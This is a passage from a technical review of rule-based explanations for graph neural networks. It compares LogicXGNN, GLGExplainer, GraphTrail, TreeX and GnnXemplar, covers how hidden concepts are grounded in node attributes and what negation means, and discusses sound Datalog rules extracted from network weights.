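The gap was large in the 2025 version. Its extracted rules were right on 90% of the 200 test graphs and the network on 80.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 19 graphs. That version fitted the trees to the true labels, whereas the final version uses the network's predictions. This change is an improvement for the first tree but makes no difference to the second, because the prediction and the label are the same on every correctly classified graph.

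Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, used rules of this kind to build SymGraph, a stand-alone classifier that learns directly from labelled graphs, without a neural network. With decision trees throughout, it reached 97.5% on BA-MultiShapes, compared with 95.0% for a GIN.

### Thresholds learned on averages

The first tree learns its thresholds on graph averages, but step 3 applies them to single nodes. If a graph's mean reaches the threshold of 0.18, at least one node must reach it too, because a mean can't exceed the largest value. But a node can reach the threshold when the graph's mean doesn't. As in the earlier nitro example, if just one node in a graph of 20 is active, with a value of 1, that node gets the bit 1 although the graph's mean is 0.05, far below the threshold.

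It already happens in the five-graph example. The test "mean at least 0.18" separates the classes perfectly, but "some node is at least 0.18" can't separate them because G1, G2 and G3 each have one node with a value of 0.2, so all five graphs contain an active node. The rule works only because p3 also requires the node to have exactly two neighbours. Such nodes occur only in G4 and G5, so the shape alone would have been enough.

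Mean pooling here measures something closer to the share of active nodes. If active nodes have the value 1 and all others 0, four of the 20 nodes must be active for the mean to reach 0.18, and in a graph of 40 nodes, eight must be. Combinations of "some node satisfies p" can express this only indirectly, through other features that vary with the share.

SymGraph replaces "some node" with counts, such as "at least two nodes satisfy p". In its decision-tree version, using only presence instead of counts lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 66.7% on a protein dataset and from 81.4% to 80.1% on Mutagenicity. Counts would still not match a network with mean pooling, which gives the same output for a graph and for a graph made of two separate copies of it, even though every count doubles. Geng and colleagues use this comparison to prove that counts are more expressive than means. That helps a classifier,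 but an explanation of a mean-pooling network would do better to use the share of nodes that satisfy each predicate.

Using several units is also difficult. Two averages can both be high because different nodes are active in each unit, but a predicate describes the bits of one node at a time. The second tree therefore has to combine separate predicates, and it may need many if the active nodes have different neighbourhoods.

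### Edges that the network cannot use

Geng and colleagues define the receptive field as the subgraph induced by all nodes within L steps of the centre, including every edge between those nodes. Some of these edges join two nodes that are each exactly L steps from the centre. Information would need one layer to cross such an edge and L more to reach the centre, so an L-layer network cannot carry it that far. The network may detect the edge indirectly if it has access to the degrees of the two nodes, but a degree does not show which nodes an edge connects.

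Suppose one graph is a ring of six nodes, another is a pair of separate triangles, and all twelve nodes have type A. The nodes all have the same unravelling and therefore the same hidden vectors, so the network must assign both graphs to the same class. But the hashes differ between the two graphs. In a one-layer network, for example, the receptive field of a triangle node is a triangle, while that of a ring node is a path of three nodes.

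The nodes that satisfy p3 in G4 and G5 all belong to triangles. If the hash includes the edge at the rim, p3 can be true in the pair of triangles but never in the ring. When the shared value is above 0.18, the rule therefore assigns the pair of triangles to class 1 and the ring to class 0, so it must mispredict the network's class for one of them.

The example contradicts the definition by giving the central nodes of G2 and G5 the same hash. Both nodes have four neighbours, but only G5 has an edge between two of them. If the hashes included that edge and the similar one in G4, there would be seven predicates instead of six. The hashes in the figure seem to leave out edges between neighbours, which would be the better choice for explaining a one-layer network.

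The two papers also give conflicting accounts of the hash's expressive power. A footnote on LogicXGNN states that hashing without attributes gives the structural patterns the same expressive power as a standard GNN. The SymGraph paper presents the same kind of hash as strictly more powerful and proves this with a six-node ring and two triangles. The second account is correct when the subgraph includes the edges between its outermost nodes. SymGraph benefits from the extra power because it learns from the data itself, but in LogicXGNN the extra power lets the rules use differences that the network ignores.

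The argument about over-smoothing has the same problem. If message passing has made two nodes' vectors indistinguishable, the rest of the network cannot treat the nodes differently. A hash that separates them again restores information about the graph that the network did not use.

The hash can also omit information that affects the network. In a GCN with the usual weights, a neighbour's influence depends on its total number of neighbours, including those outside the receptive field, so two nodes with the same hash and the same attributes around them can have different vectors.

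### Different shapes with the same hash

LogicXGNN uses Weisfeiler–Lehman hashing, which works much like message passing. In the version in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, every node without attributes starts with its degree as its label. Each round combines the labels of a node's neighbours into a new label, and the final hash summarises how often each label occurs. Graphs with the same structure always get the same hash. Graphs with different structures can sometimes share a hash too, although the documentation describes strong guarantees against this.

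One exception is a pair of graphs. The first has a hub joined to every node of a six-cycle, and the second has a hub joined to every node of two separate triangles. In both, the hub has degree 6 and the six outer nodes have degree 3. If nodes are labelled by degree, every outer node has one neighbour labelled 6 and two labelled 3, and the hub has six neighbours labelled 3. Further rounds cannot separate the graphs because the labels keep matching. The graphs still differ, since removing the hub leaves one ring in the first and two in the second.

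In IMDB-Binary, the hub with two triangles could be an actor who made two films, each with three colleagues. The hub with the six-cycle could be an actor who made six films, each with two colleagues. LogicXGNN would assign both actors the same structural pattern.

This collision matters little for describing the network, because a standard message-passing network cannot distinguish the two graphs either unless their attributes differ. But it can mislead people who read the predicate. Geng and colleagues describe nodes that share a hash as having isomorphic receptive fields, and a reader who sees a picture of one graph would not know that the predicate also includes the other.

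### Thousands of predicates

The BA-MultiShapes rules include a predicate p4495, and numbering starts at p0, so there must be at least 4,496 predicates. The 800 training graphs have about 40 nodes each, or about 32,000 in total, so the average predicate describes about seven nodes. The depth-5 rules use only 15 predicates, one of which, p113, has no effect.

Most of this variety probably comes from the graphs. The three-step neighbourhood of a node in a random graph can cover much of the graph, and few such neighbourhoods will have exactly the same shape. Any three-layer network applied to these graphs would produce the same list of hashes, even one with random weights. Only the bits depend on what the network has learned, so it would be misleading to say that it learned 4,496 concepts.

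The hash can also split one learned response into many predicates. Suppose a unit in a two-layer network detects the nitrogen of a nitro group. The two-step neighbourhood of that nitrogen has one shape in nitromethane and another in nitrobenzene, where the carbon belongs to a ring. The unit responds the same way to both, but LogicXGNN creates a separate predicate for each. A rule covering all nitro groups would have to list every shape this neighbourhood takes in the data.

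Longer lists of clauses include more that cover only rare cases. In the 2025 version, Geng and colleagues extracted 184 clauses for mutagenic molecules and 158 for the others. They found that a small number of clauses covered most molecules, while many others applied to only a few.

New graphs can contain neighbourhoods that never occurred in training, and these match no predicate. If a graph contains only such neighbourhoods, the second tree treats all predicates as absent. On Mutagenicity, the path for ¬p2 ∧ ¬p20 leads to "not mutagenic", so such a molecule would get this label whatever the network predicted.

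A predicate in LogicXGNN is therefore better understood as a type of location in the training graphs, together with the network's response there. To find out how much the network contributes, one could remove the bits and fit the second tree to the hashes alone, or take the bits from an untrained network. If the rules still matched the network's predictions just as well, the explanation would depend mainly on neighbourhood shape. This is plausible for tasks with strong structural signals, where the SymGraph paper notes that the feature part of a predicate often becomes redundant and a decision tree over the hashes is enough.

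## Mapping predicates back to node attributes

A LogicXGNN predicate pairs a neighbourhood shape with the on/off states of a few hidden units. A reader can check the shape by looking at the graph but has to run the network to check the units. Grounding replaces the units' states with conditions on observable attributes, such as "the central atom is a nitrogen". Formula searches don't need this step because they start from readable concepts. Methods that find their concepts among hidden vectors or subgraphs have to translate them afterwards. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues redescribe their activation rules in a separate search.

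### Why the way back is hard

A network computes a hidden value from a node's surroundings, and many different surroundings can produce the same value. For example, the constructed nitro-like unit has the same value for a nitro group and a phosphate. A grounding rule has to be short, cover all 133 one-hop neighbourhoods that activate the unit, and exclude the other 42,707.

Neighbours also have no fixed order, but a decision tree needs columns with a fixed meaning. The nitrogen in nitromethane has one carbon and two oxygen neighbours, which a program could list as (C, O, O), (O, C, O) or (O, O, C). A test for whether the second neighbour is an oxygen would fail for (O, C, O) and pass for the other two, although the molecule is the same.

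Continuous attributes cause a different problem, because rules that compare each value with a fixed threshold can only approximate a sloping boundary in steps. Suppose a unit is active when x + y > 1, where x is a node's own attribute, y is the average over its neighbours, and the two are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The unit is active whenever "x > 0.5 and y > 0.5" holds, but this rule covers only half of the active cases. Adding the terms "x > 0.75 and y > 0.25" and "x > 0.25 and y > 0.75" raises the coverage to 75%, and reaching 90% takes at least nine terms.

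Many explanations show an example subgraph instead of a rule. Suppose the example is a nitrogen bonded to a carbon and two oxygens. A reader can't tell whether the carbon matters, whether the central atom has to be a nitrogen, or whether a third oxygen would also work. A program that searches for exact copies of the example treats every detail as a requirement, so it misses nitro groups attached to another nitrogen.

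### GLGExplainer: one member for each cluster

GLGExplainer, the method of Azzolin and colleagues, builds its concepts from local explanations:

1. PGExplainer marks the important edges of each graph. Each connected piece of the marked part is a local explanation.
2. A second GNN turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
3. Training places a few prototypes among these vectors, and each piece belongs to its nearest prototype. There were six prototypes for BA-MultiShapes and two for Mutagenicity.
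4. A small network predicts the original GNN's output from the list of prototypes present in a graph. Its design allows a Boolean formula to be read off it.
5. For each prototype in the formula, the reader sees the piece that lies closest to it.

The formulas can show what the network does even when the network is wrong. On BA-MultiShapes, the network misclassified every training graph that contained a house, a wheel and a grid, and GLGExplainer's formula put that combination in the same wrong class.

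The last step is the weak one because it grounds a whole cluster in a single member, which works only if the members are alike. Azzolin and colleagues report a purity of 1.00 for the Mutagenicity clusters, meaning that the pieces in each cluster have the same label. But they labeled every piece without a known motif "Others", so a cluster of chlorine atoms, carbon chains and amines would count as perfectly pure.

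In 2024, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, in *GRAPHTRAIL*, drew five random members from each cluster and found that they often differed. In one MUTAG run, five members included four kinds of subgraph. When they replaced the clusters with their representatives and searched for those in the test graphs, agreement with the network fell on all four datasets. (Their introduction states that GLGExplainer picks the representative at random. In fact it picks the closest piece, as their own experiments section explains.)

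Even with good representatives, rules for different classes can also conflict, because each piece belongs to exactly one cluster but a small subgraph can be part of a larger one. Geng and colleagues found such a pair in GLGExplainer's rules for Mutagenicity, with the smaller subgraph assigned to one class and the larger to the other. Every molecule that contains the larger subgraph also contains the smaller, so it matches both classes. Adding "and not the smaller one" to the rule for the larger subgraph would not help, because no molecule could then satisfy that rule.

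GLGExplainer has also been difficult to reproduce. For Mutagenicity, Azzolin and colleagues used PGExplainer's original set-up, and Armgaan and colleagues point out that its code trains only on graphs that contain an NO₂ or NH₂ group. When all training graphs were included, the explanations became more varied and the results got worse. GLGExplainer may therefore have found NO₂ partly because of how the training graphs were chosen. Armgaan and colleagues wrote to GLGExplainer's developers about the discrepancies and received no reply. The developers told Geng and colleagues that they too had trouble reproducing results consistently, because of "high stochasticity" in training. The GLGExplainer paper acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the local explanations.

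### GraphTrail: computation trees drawn as subgraphs

GraphTrail uses computation trees as its concepts and does not use a local explainer. Computation trees are the same as the unravellings that determine a node's hidden vector. A graph with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs but has only n computation trees, so the search is much smaller.

GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, which here is the average improvement in the network's predictions when a tree joins a random subset of the other trees. For each subset, the network pools only the nodes whose trees belong to it. GraphTrail then keeps the highest-ranked trees and searches for a short Boolean formula over them that matches the network's predictions. When the trees were chosen at random instead, the formula's agreement with the network on BA-MultiShapes fell from 0.86 to 0.54.

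Up to this point, GraphTrail's concepts stay within the limits of message passing. GraphTrail then makes them readable by replacing each tree with the most frequent neighbourhood that produces it. But different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree, as in the earlier example of nonane (a chain) and cyclohexane (a ring). If the ring is more common in the data, GraphTrail draws a ring, even though the network would respond to the chain in the same way.

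Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping any subgraph in the formula for another with the same trees does not change the formula's fidelity. They describe the choice between subgraphs and trees as a dilemma between interpretability and faithfulness.

The released code had a more basic fault. According to Geng and colleagues, it combined two versions of each tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers, by matching positions in two lists that were not always in the same order. For example, a carbon (node 5) might be bonded to three hydrogens (nodes 2, 3 and 4). If the types are listed as C, H, H, H and the numbers as 2, 5, 3, 4, the code labels node 2 as carbon and node 5 as hydrogen. The bonds still meet at node 5, so the drawing shows a hydrogen with three bonds.

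A comment in the code marks the assumption about the order as "! Incorrect". Geng and colleagues write that GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the bug and agreed that impossible fragments, such as a hydrogen in a ring, can occur. They also write that the developers had redrawn subgraphs by hand for the GraphTrail paper, which mentions neither the bug nor the redrawing. The paper reports that the formula for Mutagenicity includes six of eight known toxicophores, two of them only as possible extensions of the fragments shown. That finding depends on the drawings and needs to be checked with corrected code.

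The developers also told Geng and colleagues that the bug does not affect fidelity, because GraphTrail measures fidelity on the trees. This is correct, but it also means that the error could not be detected from the score. It is less clear how often the drawings are wrong. According to the introduction to the LogicXGNN paper, none of GraphTrail's fragments for Mutagenicity was chemically valid, but the paper's results show that an average of 62% were valid over three runs, and none for BBBP. Correcting the code should remove the impossible fragments, but each drawing would still show only one of the neighbourhoods that share a tree.

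### Orbits and grounding trees

LogicXGNN learns conditions on attributes instead of relying on one example. All nodes that satisfy a predicate have the same neighbourhood shape, so the method can match positions across neighbourhoods and compare the attributes there.

To do this, it divides the nodes of the shape into orbits, which are sets of nodes that the symmetries of the graph can exchange. In a one-layer network, a node with three unlinked neighbours has a star-shaped neighbourhood. The centre is one orbit and the three neighbours are another, because swapping any two of them leaves the shape unchanged. Geng and colleagues put the orbits in order as follows:

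1. The orbit that contains the central node, called the anchor, comes first.
2. Smaller orbits come before larger ones.
3. The degrees of the nodes break ties in size.
4. The distances from the anchor break any remaining ties.
5. If orbits are still tied, the node identifiers decide.

The method then summarises each orbit and joins the summaries into one vector, Z. An orbit with one node contributes that node's attributes. A larger orbit contributes the frequency of each value if the attributes are discrete, or the average if they are continuous. For the nitro nitrogen in nitromethane, Z contains "nitrogen" for the centre and "one carbon, two oxygens" for the neighbours, whatever order the program lists them in.

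Finally, LogicXGNN fits a decision tree for each shape. The tree takes the Z vectors of the training nodes with that shape and predicts which predicate each node satisfies. Since these predicates share a shape, they differ only in their activation bits, and the tree's splits express that difference in terms of attributes.

A method that works shape by shape has to split up the rule for a single unit. For the constructed nitro-like unit, with its threshold at zero, perfect trees would give these conditions:

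| Number of neighbours | The unit is active when |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | never |
| 2 | the centre is a nitrogen and both neighbours are oxygens |
| 3 | the centre is a nitrogen and at least two neighbours are oxygens |
| 4 | the centre is a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours, or all four neighbours are oxygens |

For atoms with at most four neighbours, together they are equivalent to the exact rule, (N ∧ ◇≥2 O) ∨ ◇≥4 O. The exact rule is much shorter because it has no separate terms for the number of neighbours.

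### The type A or type B example

In Geng and colleagues' example with five graphs, predicates p1 and p2 both describe nodes with one neighbour, but the unit is off for p1 and on for p2. Of the 14 such nodes, 11 satisfy p1 and three satisfy p2.

Node 1 has degree 1 and type A, and its neighbour has degree 3 and type B, so its vector is

Z = (1, A, 3, B)

With type A coded as 0 and type B as 1, the tree needs only one split. A node satisfies p1 if its second entry is at most 0.5, and p2 otherwise. When grounded, p1 is therefore "a node of type A with one neighbour" and p2 is "a node of type B with one neighbour".

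This works only because the example treats the centre as a separate orbit, an option that Geng and colleagues mention in a footnote. The neighbourhood consists of two linked nodes that a symmetry can swap, so under the general definition they form a single orbit, and Z would contain only their combined attributes. If a type A node and a type B node were each other's only neighbour, they would then get the same vector.

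Separating the centre from the other nodes in its orbit is not always enough. In a ring of six nodes, all nodes belong to one orbit. Separating the centre would still leave the other five grouped together, although they lie one, two or three steps away from it and affect the network differently. The method should use only symmetries that leave the centre in place, which would divide the five nodes into two pairs and a single node.

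### A molecular rule and a continuous one

Geng and colleagues illustrate their grounding rules for molecules with predicate p36 from BBBP. (It does not occur in the depth-3 class rules that they print for this dataset.) The rule uses one atom, labelled orbit 2, and an orbit of four edges, labelled orbit 3. A molecule can satisfy it in two ways:

- orbit 2 is an oxygen, and at least one of the four edges joins a carbon to an oxygen;
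- orbit 2 is not an oxygen, at least two of the edges join a carbon to an oxygen, and none joins a carbon to a nitrogen.

| Orbit 2 | Carbon–oxygen edges | Carbon–nitrogen edges | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 1 | 3 | yes |
| oxygen | 0 | 0 | no |
| carbon | 2 | 0 | yes |
| carbon | 2 | 1 | no |
| carbon | 1 | 0 | no |

The condition "orbit 2 is not an oxygen" is redundant, because a neighbourhood with an oxygen at orbit 2 and two carbon–oxygen edges already satisfies the first case. The conditions also apply only to neighbourhoods of the right shape, so a chemist needs to see the drawing as well as the formula. Alongside the rule, LogicXGNN shows the five most frequent subgraphs that satisfy the predicate and the share of cases in which each occurs.

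The formal definition of Z includes only nodes, but the edge orbit in this example adds useful information. Suppose a centre has two arms with two atoms each. Reading outwards, the arms are N–O and C–C in one molecule, and N–C and C–O in another. Both molecules have a nitrogen and a carbon in the inner positions and an oxygen and a carbon in the outer ones, so the node orbits give identical counts. A two-layer network can tell them apart, because only the first has a nitrogen next to an oxygen. Counting pairs of linked atoms captures this difference. With longer arms, different molecules could also have the same pair counts.

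The continuous example, for a predicate called p38, comes from a subset of Mutagenicity in which Geng and colleagues replaced the atom types with random numbers. One of its cases requires that

- attribute 0 of orbit 0 is above 0.94;
- attribute 1 of orbit 3, averaged over the orbit, is above 0.04;
- attribute 4 of orbit 2 is at most 0.14.

It shows that the method can produce rules for continuous attributes, where searching for exact copies of a subgraph is useless. We can't judge from it whether the rules are good, because the attributes have no meaning and Geng and colleagues report no accuracy for this case.

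Averaging over an orbit can also lose information. Two interchangeable neighbours with values 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two with 0.5 each. A first-layer unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.6) outputs 0.3 and 0 for the first pair, and 0 for both neighbours in the second. A second layer can respond to this difference, which is not available to a tree that receives only the average.

### When the order of orbits depends on numbering

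A decision tree can learn from Z only if each position has the same meaning in every copy of a shape. Geng and colleagues state that their ordering can be reproduced across isomorphic subgraphs. A counterexample is the seven-node graph with anchor a and edges a–b, a–c, b–d, b–e, d–e, c–f and c–g. Node b belongs to a triangle and c does not, so no symmetry can exchange them.

| Orbit | Size | Degrees | Distance from a |
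|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| d, e | 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| f, g | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The orbits of b and c have the same size, degree and distance, which leaves only the node identifiers to order them. Identifiers are arbitrary numbers, so b can come first in one copy of the graph and c in another.

Suppose all seven nodes lie in the receptive field of a three-layer network, and a hidden predicate is true when b is a nitrogen and false when c is. All other atoms are carbons. In the first copy, b is the nitrogen and has the lower number. In the second, c is the nitrogen and has the lower number. Both copies have a nitrogen in the second position of Z and carbons everywhere else, but the predicate is true only in the first, so no decision tree can classify both correctly.

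The published proof does not rule this out. It shows that the order is fixed once the graph and its node identifiers are fixed, and a remark after the proof limits the result to repeated runs on the same graph. Canonical labelling, a standard technique that numbers isomorphic graphs consistently, could replace the identifiers in the last step. It is unknown how often such ties occur in the benchmark datasets.

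The same example causes a different problem in a two-layer network. The edge d–e is at the boundary of the receptive field, where the network cannot use it directly. Unless node degrees affect the calculation, b and c play identical roles, and swapping the attributes of their branches leaves the hidden vector of a unchanged. But b and c are still in different orbits, so the tree has to learn the same condition twice.

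### Shapes with only one activation pattern

If all training nodes with a given shape have the same activation bits, the tree has nothing to separate, so the grounding rule consists of the shape alone.

This happens to p3, the predicate that decides the class in the five-graph example, because the unit is active at every training node with two neighbours. Geng and colleagues therefore ground p3 as "has degree 2", and the class rule becomes "a graph belongs to class 1 if and only if some node has degree 2".

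A path of three nodes would satisfy this rule because its middle node has degree 2. But that node's neighbours have degree 1, a combination that does not occur in the training graphs. If the unit's value there were 0.1, below the 0.18 threshold, the hidden predicate would be false even though its grounding was true.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the constructed nitro-like unit is inactive at every training atom with four neighbours, because the training molecules contain no phosphates or sulfates. The only predicate for this shape then has the bit 0, and its grounding is "has four neighbours". A phosphate would satisfy that rule even though the unit is active there. For atoms with at most one neighbour, a rule based on shape alone is correct, because the unit can never be active at such atoms.

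The problem may be common, because datasets such as BA-MultiShapes contain many rare shapes, and a shape that occurs only once can have only one activation pattern. More training graphs would help, as would running the network on the same shape with different attributes and recording whether the bits change. For p3, changing the type of the central node or attaching more nodes to its neighbours would test whether p3 depends only on degree.

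The published results do not show how serious these errors are for individual predicates. LogicXGNN's fidelity scores compare the final class predictions, and two wrong groundings can still lead to the right class. A more direct test would check each grounded rule against its hidden predicate on new graphs and report precision and coverage.

### Reading rules back onto recorded occurrences

Another approach is to record where each concept occurs. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* takes this approach with a method called TreeX, which clusters the hidden vectors of the nodes within each graph and turns each cluster into a subgraph. The subgraph contains the edges that lie in the receptive fields of at least five nodes in the cluster. If no edge meets this threshold, TreeX keeps the edges that lie in the most receptive fields.

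TreeX then clusters the average vectors of these local groups across all training graphs into global concepts and counts how often each concept occurs in each graph. When a rule applies to a new graph, TreeX can highlight the actual edges in that graph where the rule's concepts occur, so different occurrences of the same concept can look different.

TreeX still illustrates each concept with one prototype, but chooses it more carefully than GLGExplainer. It keeps only the subgraphs with the most common number of nodes and edges, then those with the most common degrees, and picks the one closest to the centre of the cluster.

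TreeX shows the user where a concept occurs but gives no grounding rule, meaning a condition on atoms and bonds that would predict the concept. To find out whether a concept occurs in a new molecule, TreeX has to compute the molecule's hidden vectors and compare them with the stored clusters. The paper treats its agreement score as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity, but the score tests rules whose concepts come from hidden vectors rather than from the subgraphs that the user sees.

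### Rules in natural language

Matching subgraphs is least practical in large networks of documents or people, where a node can have hundreds of neighbours and hundreds of numerical attributes. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such graphs that classifies single nodes and explains each class through exemplars, which are nodes whose hidden vectors are typical of many other nodes.

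To find exemplars, GnnXemplar looks up each node's nearest neighbours among the hidden vectors of nodes with the same predicted class. A node that appears in many of these neighbour lists is a good exemplar. The method adds exemplars one at a time, always choosing the one that represents the most nodes not yet covered.

A language model then receives a sample of nodes that an exemplar represents and a sample of other nodes, and writes a short Python function that should return "true" only for the first group. The method tests the function and returns the errors to the model, repeating this until the function is accurate enough or the method reaches a limit. The language model then translates the code into English. The rule for a class is true if the function for any of its exemplars returns "true".

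For each node, the model receives the node's attributes and a summary of its neighbourhood rather than the whole neighbourhood. The summary contains the mix of predicted classes at each distance and, for each attribute, the average difference between the exemplar and the nodes at that distance. It does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and it works with continuous attributes. Agreement with the network ranged from 78% to 93% on eight datasets. In a survey of 60 people, participants preferred the text to a drawing of the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons, although this measures preference, not understanding.

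Many of the rules are only partly grounded because the summaries include the network's predictions for neighbouring nodes. In one dataset, inactive users are connected mainly to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described them as connected to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues found that the network had misclassified the neighbours as inactive. The rule correctly revealed this error, but it was false as a description of the users' real activity.

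The fidelity tests also run the Python code, not the English sentence, so a mistake in the translation would leave the score unchanged, just as GraphTrail's drawing error did.

### What a negated concept means

Class rules often require that a concept be absent, and "absent" can mean quite different things:

| Method | A negated concept is true when |
|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | no highlighted piece of the graph belongs to the cluster |
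| GraphTrail | no node has exactly this computation tree |
| LogicXGNN | no node has both the shape and the required attributes |
| TreeX | no local group of nodes belongs to the concept's cluster |
| GnnXemplar | a stated condition on the node or its summary is false |

With GLGExplainer, a molecule that contains a nitro group can still satisfy "not nitro", because PGExplainer may not have highlighted the group. This is harder to notice in the printed formulas because Azzolin and colleagues omit negated concepts for readability, so the reader has to remember that any concept missing from a clause is negated.

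GraphTrail's negations change their meaning when subgraphs replace the trees. For example, a carbon with exactly two carbon neighbours has a different tree from a carbon with three, but the subgraph for the first, a chain of three carbons, also occurs around the second. A molecule can therefore lack the tree but contain the subgraph. If the subgraph is chemically impossible, its negation is true of every molecule and explains nothing. Geng and colleagues found that GraphTrail's rules, which describe only one class, classified all molecules of the other class correctly in this way.

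Negating a predicate in LogicXGNN reverses the direction of any error in its grounding. For example, "has degree 2" is too broad for p3, so "no node has degree 2" is too narrow for the negation of p3.

TreeX shows a negated concept as the absence of its prototype. This can be wrong, since a graph may contain a copy of the prototype whose hidden vectors fall into another cluster. Rule learning also uses graded values for presence and absence. A concept that occurs n times has a presence of 1 − exp(−n/τ), where τ is a setting between 0 and 1, and its negation has a value of exp(−n/τ). With τ = 1, a single occurrence gives the concept 0.63 and its negation 0.37.

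In GnnXemplar, the code can use any Boolean operator, so a negation such as "fewer than 10% of neighbours belong to this class" has a definite meaning. But the summaries contain only attributes and proportions, so a rule cannot exclude a particular arrangement of nodes.

Negations can matter a great deal when classes depend on something being absent. The TreeX paper tests this on BA-Neg, an artificial dataset in which some classes are defined by missing shapes. Without negations, agreement between TreeX's class probabilities and the network's fell from 92% to 72%. On Mutagenicity, agreement hardly changed (79% with negations and 80% without), although the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities became much less accurate.

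## Rules that hold by proof or by construction

A grounding rule learned from data can be wrong about any neighbourhood that the data did not contain. Researchers can avoid such errors by proving from a network's weights that a rule holds on every possible graph. They can also build the network out of rules, so that it computes its output by applying them.

### What a sound rule guarantees

Most of the proofs concern knowledge graphs, in which nodes represent things such as people and universities, and edges represent relations such as "advises". A fact is a label on a node or a relation between two nodes. Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, so researchers train GNNs to predict the missing facts. In the basic set-up, the last layer has one unit for each label, and the network predicts a label at a node when the label's unit reaches a threshold t there. Each prediction is therefore a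 hidden predicate on a single unit, except that the test is "at least t" instead of "above τ".

Researchers usually write the rules in Datalog, a language of if–then statements without negation, such as "ResearchAssistant(x) → GraduateStudent(x)". A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts the right side wherever the left side holds, so the rule's precision is always 1. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything the network predicts, so its coverage is 1.

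Soundness does not guarantee high coverage, since a sound rule's condition may almost never hold. A rule is sound relative to the network, so a sound rule can still be false about the world.

### Checking a rule on one small graph

It may seem impossible to check a rule on infinitely many graphs, but non-negative weights make it easy. Take the constructed nitro-like unit and add a second-layer unit q that looks for the oxygens of a nitro group:

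h(v) = ReLU( 2·[v is nitrogen] + number of oxygen neighbours − 3 )

q(v) = ReLU( [v is oxygen] + sum of h over the neighbours − 1 )

The biases are negative, but all the weights are positive. Adding an atom, a bond or a label never lowers the counts in the first formula, so h cannot fall at any existing node. For the same reason, q cannot fall either.

Now consider the rule

O(x) ∧ bond(x, y) ∧ N(y) ∧ bond(y, z) ∧ O(z) ∧ x ≠ z → q(x) > 0

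The smallest graph that satisfies the left side has three atoms, O–N–O. In this graph, h is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 at the nitrogen, and q is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at x. Any other graph that satisfies the left side contains this pattern plus further facts, which cannot lower q. Running the network once on O–N–O therefore proves the rule for all such graphs.

The check must also cover cases where different variables stand for the same node. If x and y are the same node, or y and z are, that node has two labels and a bond to itself. No molecule has such a node, but the network accepts these inputs, and the rule holds in both cases. Without the condition x ≠ z, x and z could also be the same oxygen. The nitrogen would then have only one oxygen neighbour, h and q would both be 0, and the rule would be unsound. Any input on which the check fails is a counterexample to the rule.

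*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, by Tena Cucala and co-authors, introduced such monotonic networks with maximum aggregation. A 2023 paper by the same group extended the results to sums. In both cases the group could construct a finite Datalog program equivalent to the network. This is possible with sums because once enough neighbours have pushed a value past the threshold, further neighbours cannot change the answer.

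### How new facts affect each unit

Ordinary training produces negative weights as well. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, examined whether any sound rules survive in that case. A relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) has a separate weight matrix for each relation, and their version aggregates by summing. They classify each unit, which they call a channel, by how its value can change when someone adds facts to the input. The classification needs only the signs of the weights and works layer by layer, starting from the input features, which can only increase:

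| Class | Effect of new facts | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | never lower the value | no negative weights, and no input from unsafe units |
| Increasing | never lower the value | as for safe units, but negative weights on the node's own decreasing units are also allowed |
| Decreasing | never raise the value | the same with the signs reversed |
| Stable | never change the value | no input except from the node's own stable units |
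| Undetermined | could do either | all other cases |

An increasing unit cannot take input from its neighbours' decreasing units, whatever the sign of the weight. New facts can lower the values at existing neighbours, but they can also introduce a neighbour that adds to the sum, so the sum could rise or fall.

The small-graph check works for increasing and stable units. Stable units are a degenerate case, although Morris and colleagues do not discuss this. By their definition, every input feature is increasing, so a stable unit cannot depend on any feature and must have the same value at every node of every graph. If it is an output unit, the network predicts its label either at every node or at none. If the network predicts the label at every node, every rule for that label is sound, whatever its condition.

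Among the remaining units, an output unit has no sound Datalog rules if it is unbounded, meaning that adding facts can make its value arbitrarily low. For example, the unit ReLU(number of oxygen neighbours − number of carbon neighbours) is unbounded. Whatever condition a rule places on a node, one can satisfy it and then attach carbons until the unit is 0. The condition still holds because Datalog rules cannot require that something be absent, so the rule is not sound.

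In deeper networks, the added facts form a chain that ends at the target node. The far end has many copies of one labelled node, and their effect passes along the chain through one relation per layer. If the effect on the target is negative, enough copies will push the unit's output below any threshold its activation function can fall below. To find such chains, Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of labels and relations for each network.

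A very small negative weight is enough to make a rule unsound. Suppose an output unit has a threshold of 1, a value of 3 on the smallest graph for some rule, and a weight of −0.01 on the sum of h over its neighbours. If we attach a carbon with d oxygen neighbours of its own, that carbon's h is d − 3, so the output becomes 3 − 0.01(d − 3), which drops below 1 when d reaches 204. No atom has 204 neighbours, but a country or a university in a knowledge graph easily could. How much an unsound rule matters therefore depends on the graphs the network is applied to.

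A unit can also be undetermined without being unbounded. The direction h − g picks out the nitro nitrogen exactly. A next-layer unit that computes it is undetermined because it has a negative weight on g, the unit for four or more oxygen neighbours. But "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours" is a sound rule for the unit, because further oxygens raise g no faster than h. Such units hardly ever appeared in the experiments, where the stable, increasing and unbounded units almost always added up to 100%.

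### What ordinary training produced

Morris and colleagues trained two-layer networks on standard benchmarks and on datasets with planted rules, which are made by adding all the consequences of a rule such as "R(x, y) → S(x, y)" to an existing knowledge graph. With ordinary training, every output unit was unbounded on every dataset, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of the networks. This was true even on WN-superhier, where most positive examples follow from very simple rules and accuracy was 99.7%.

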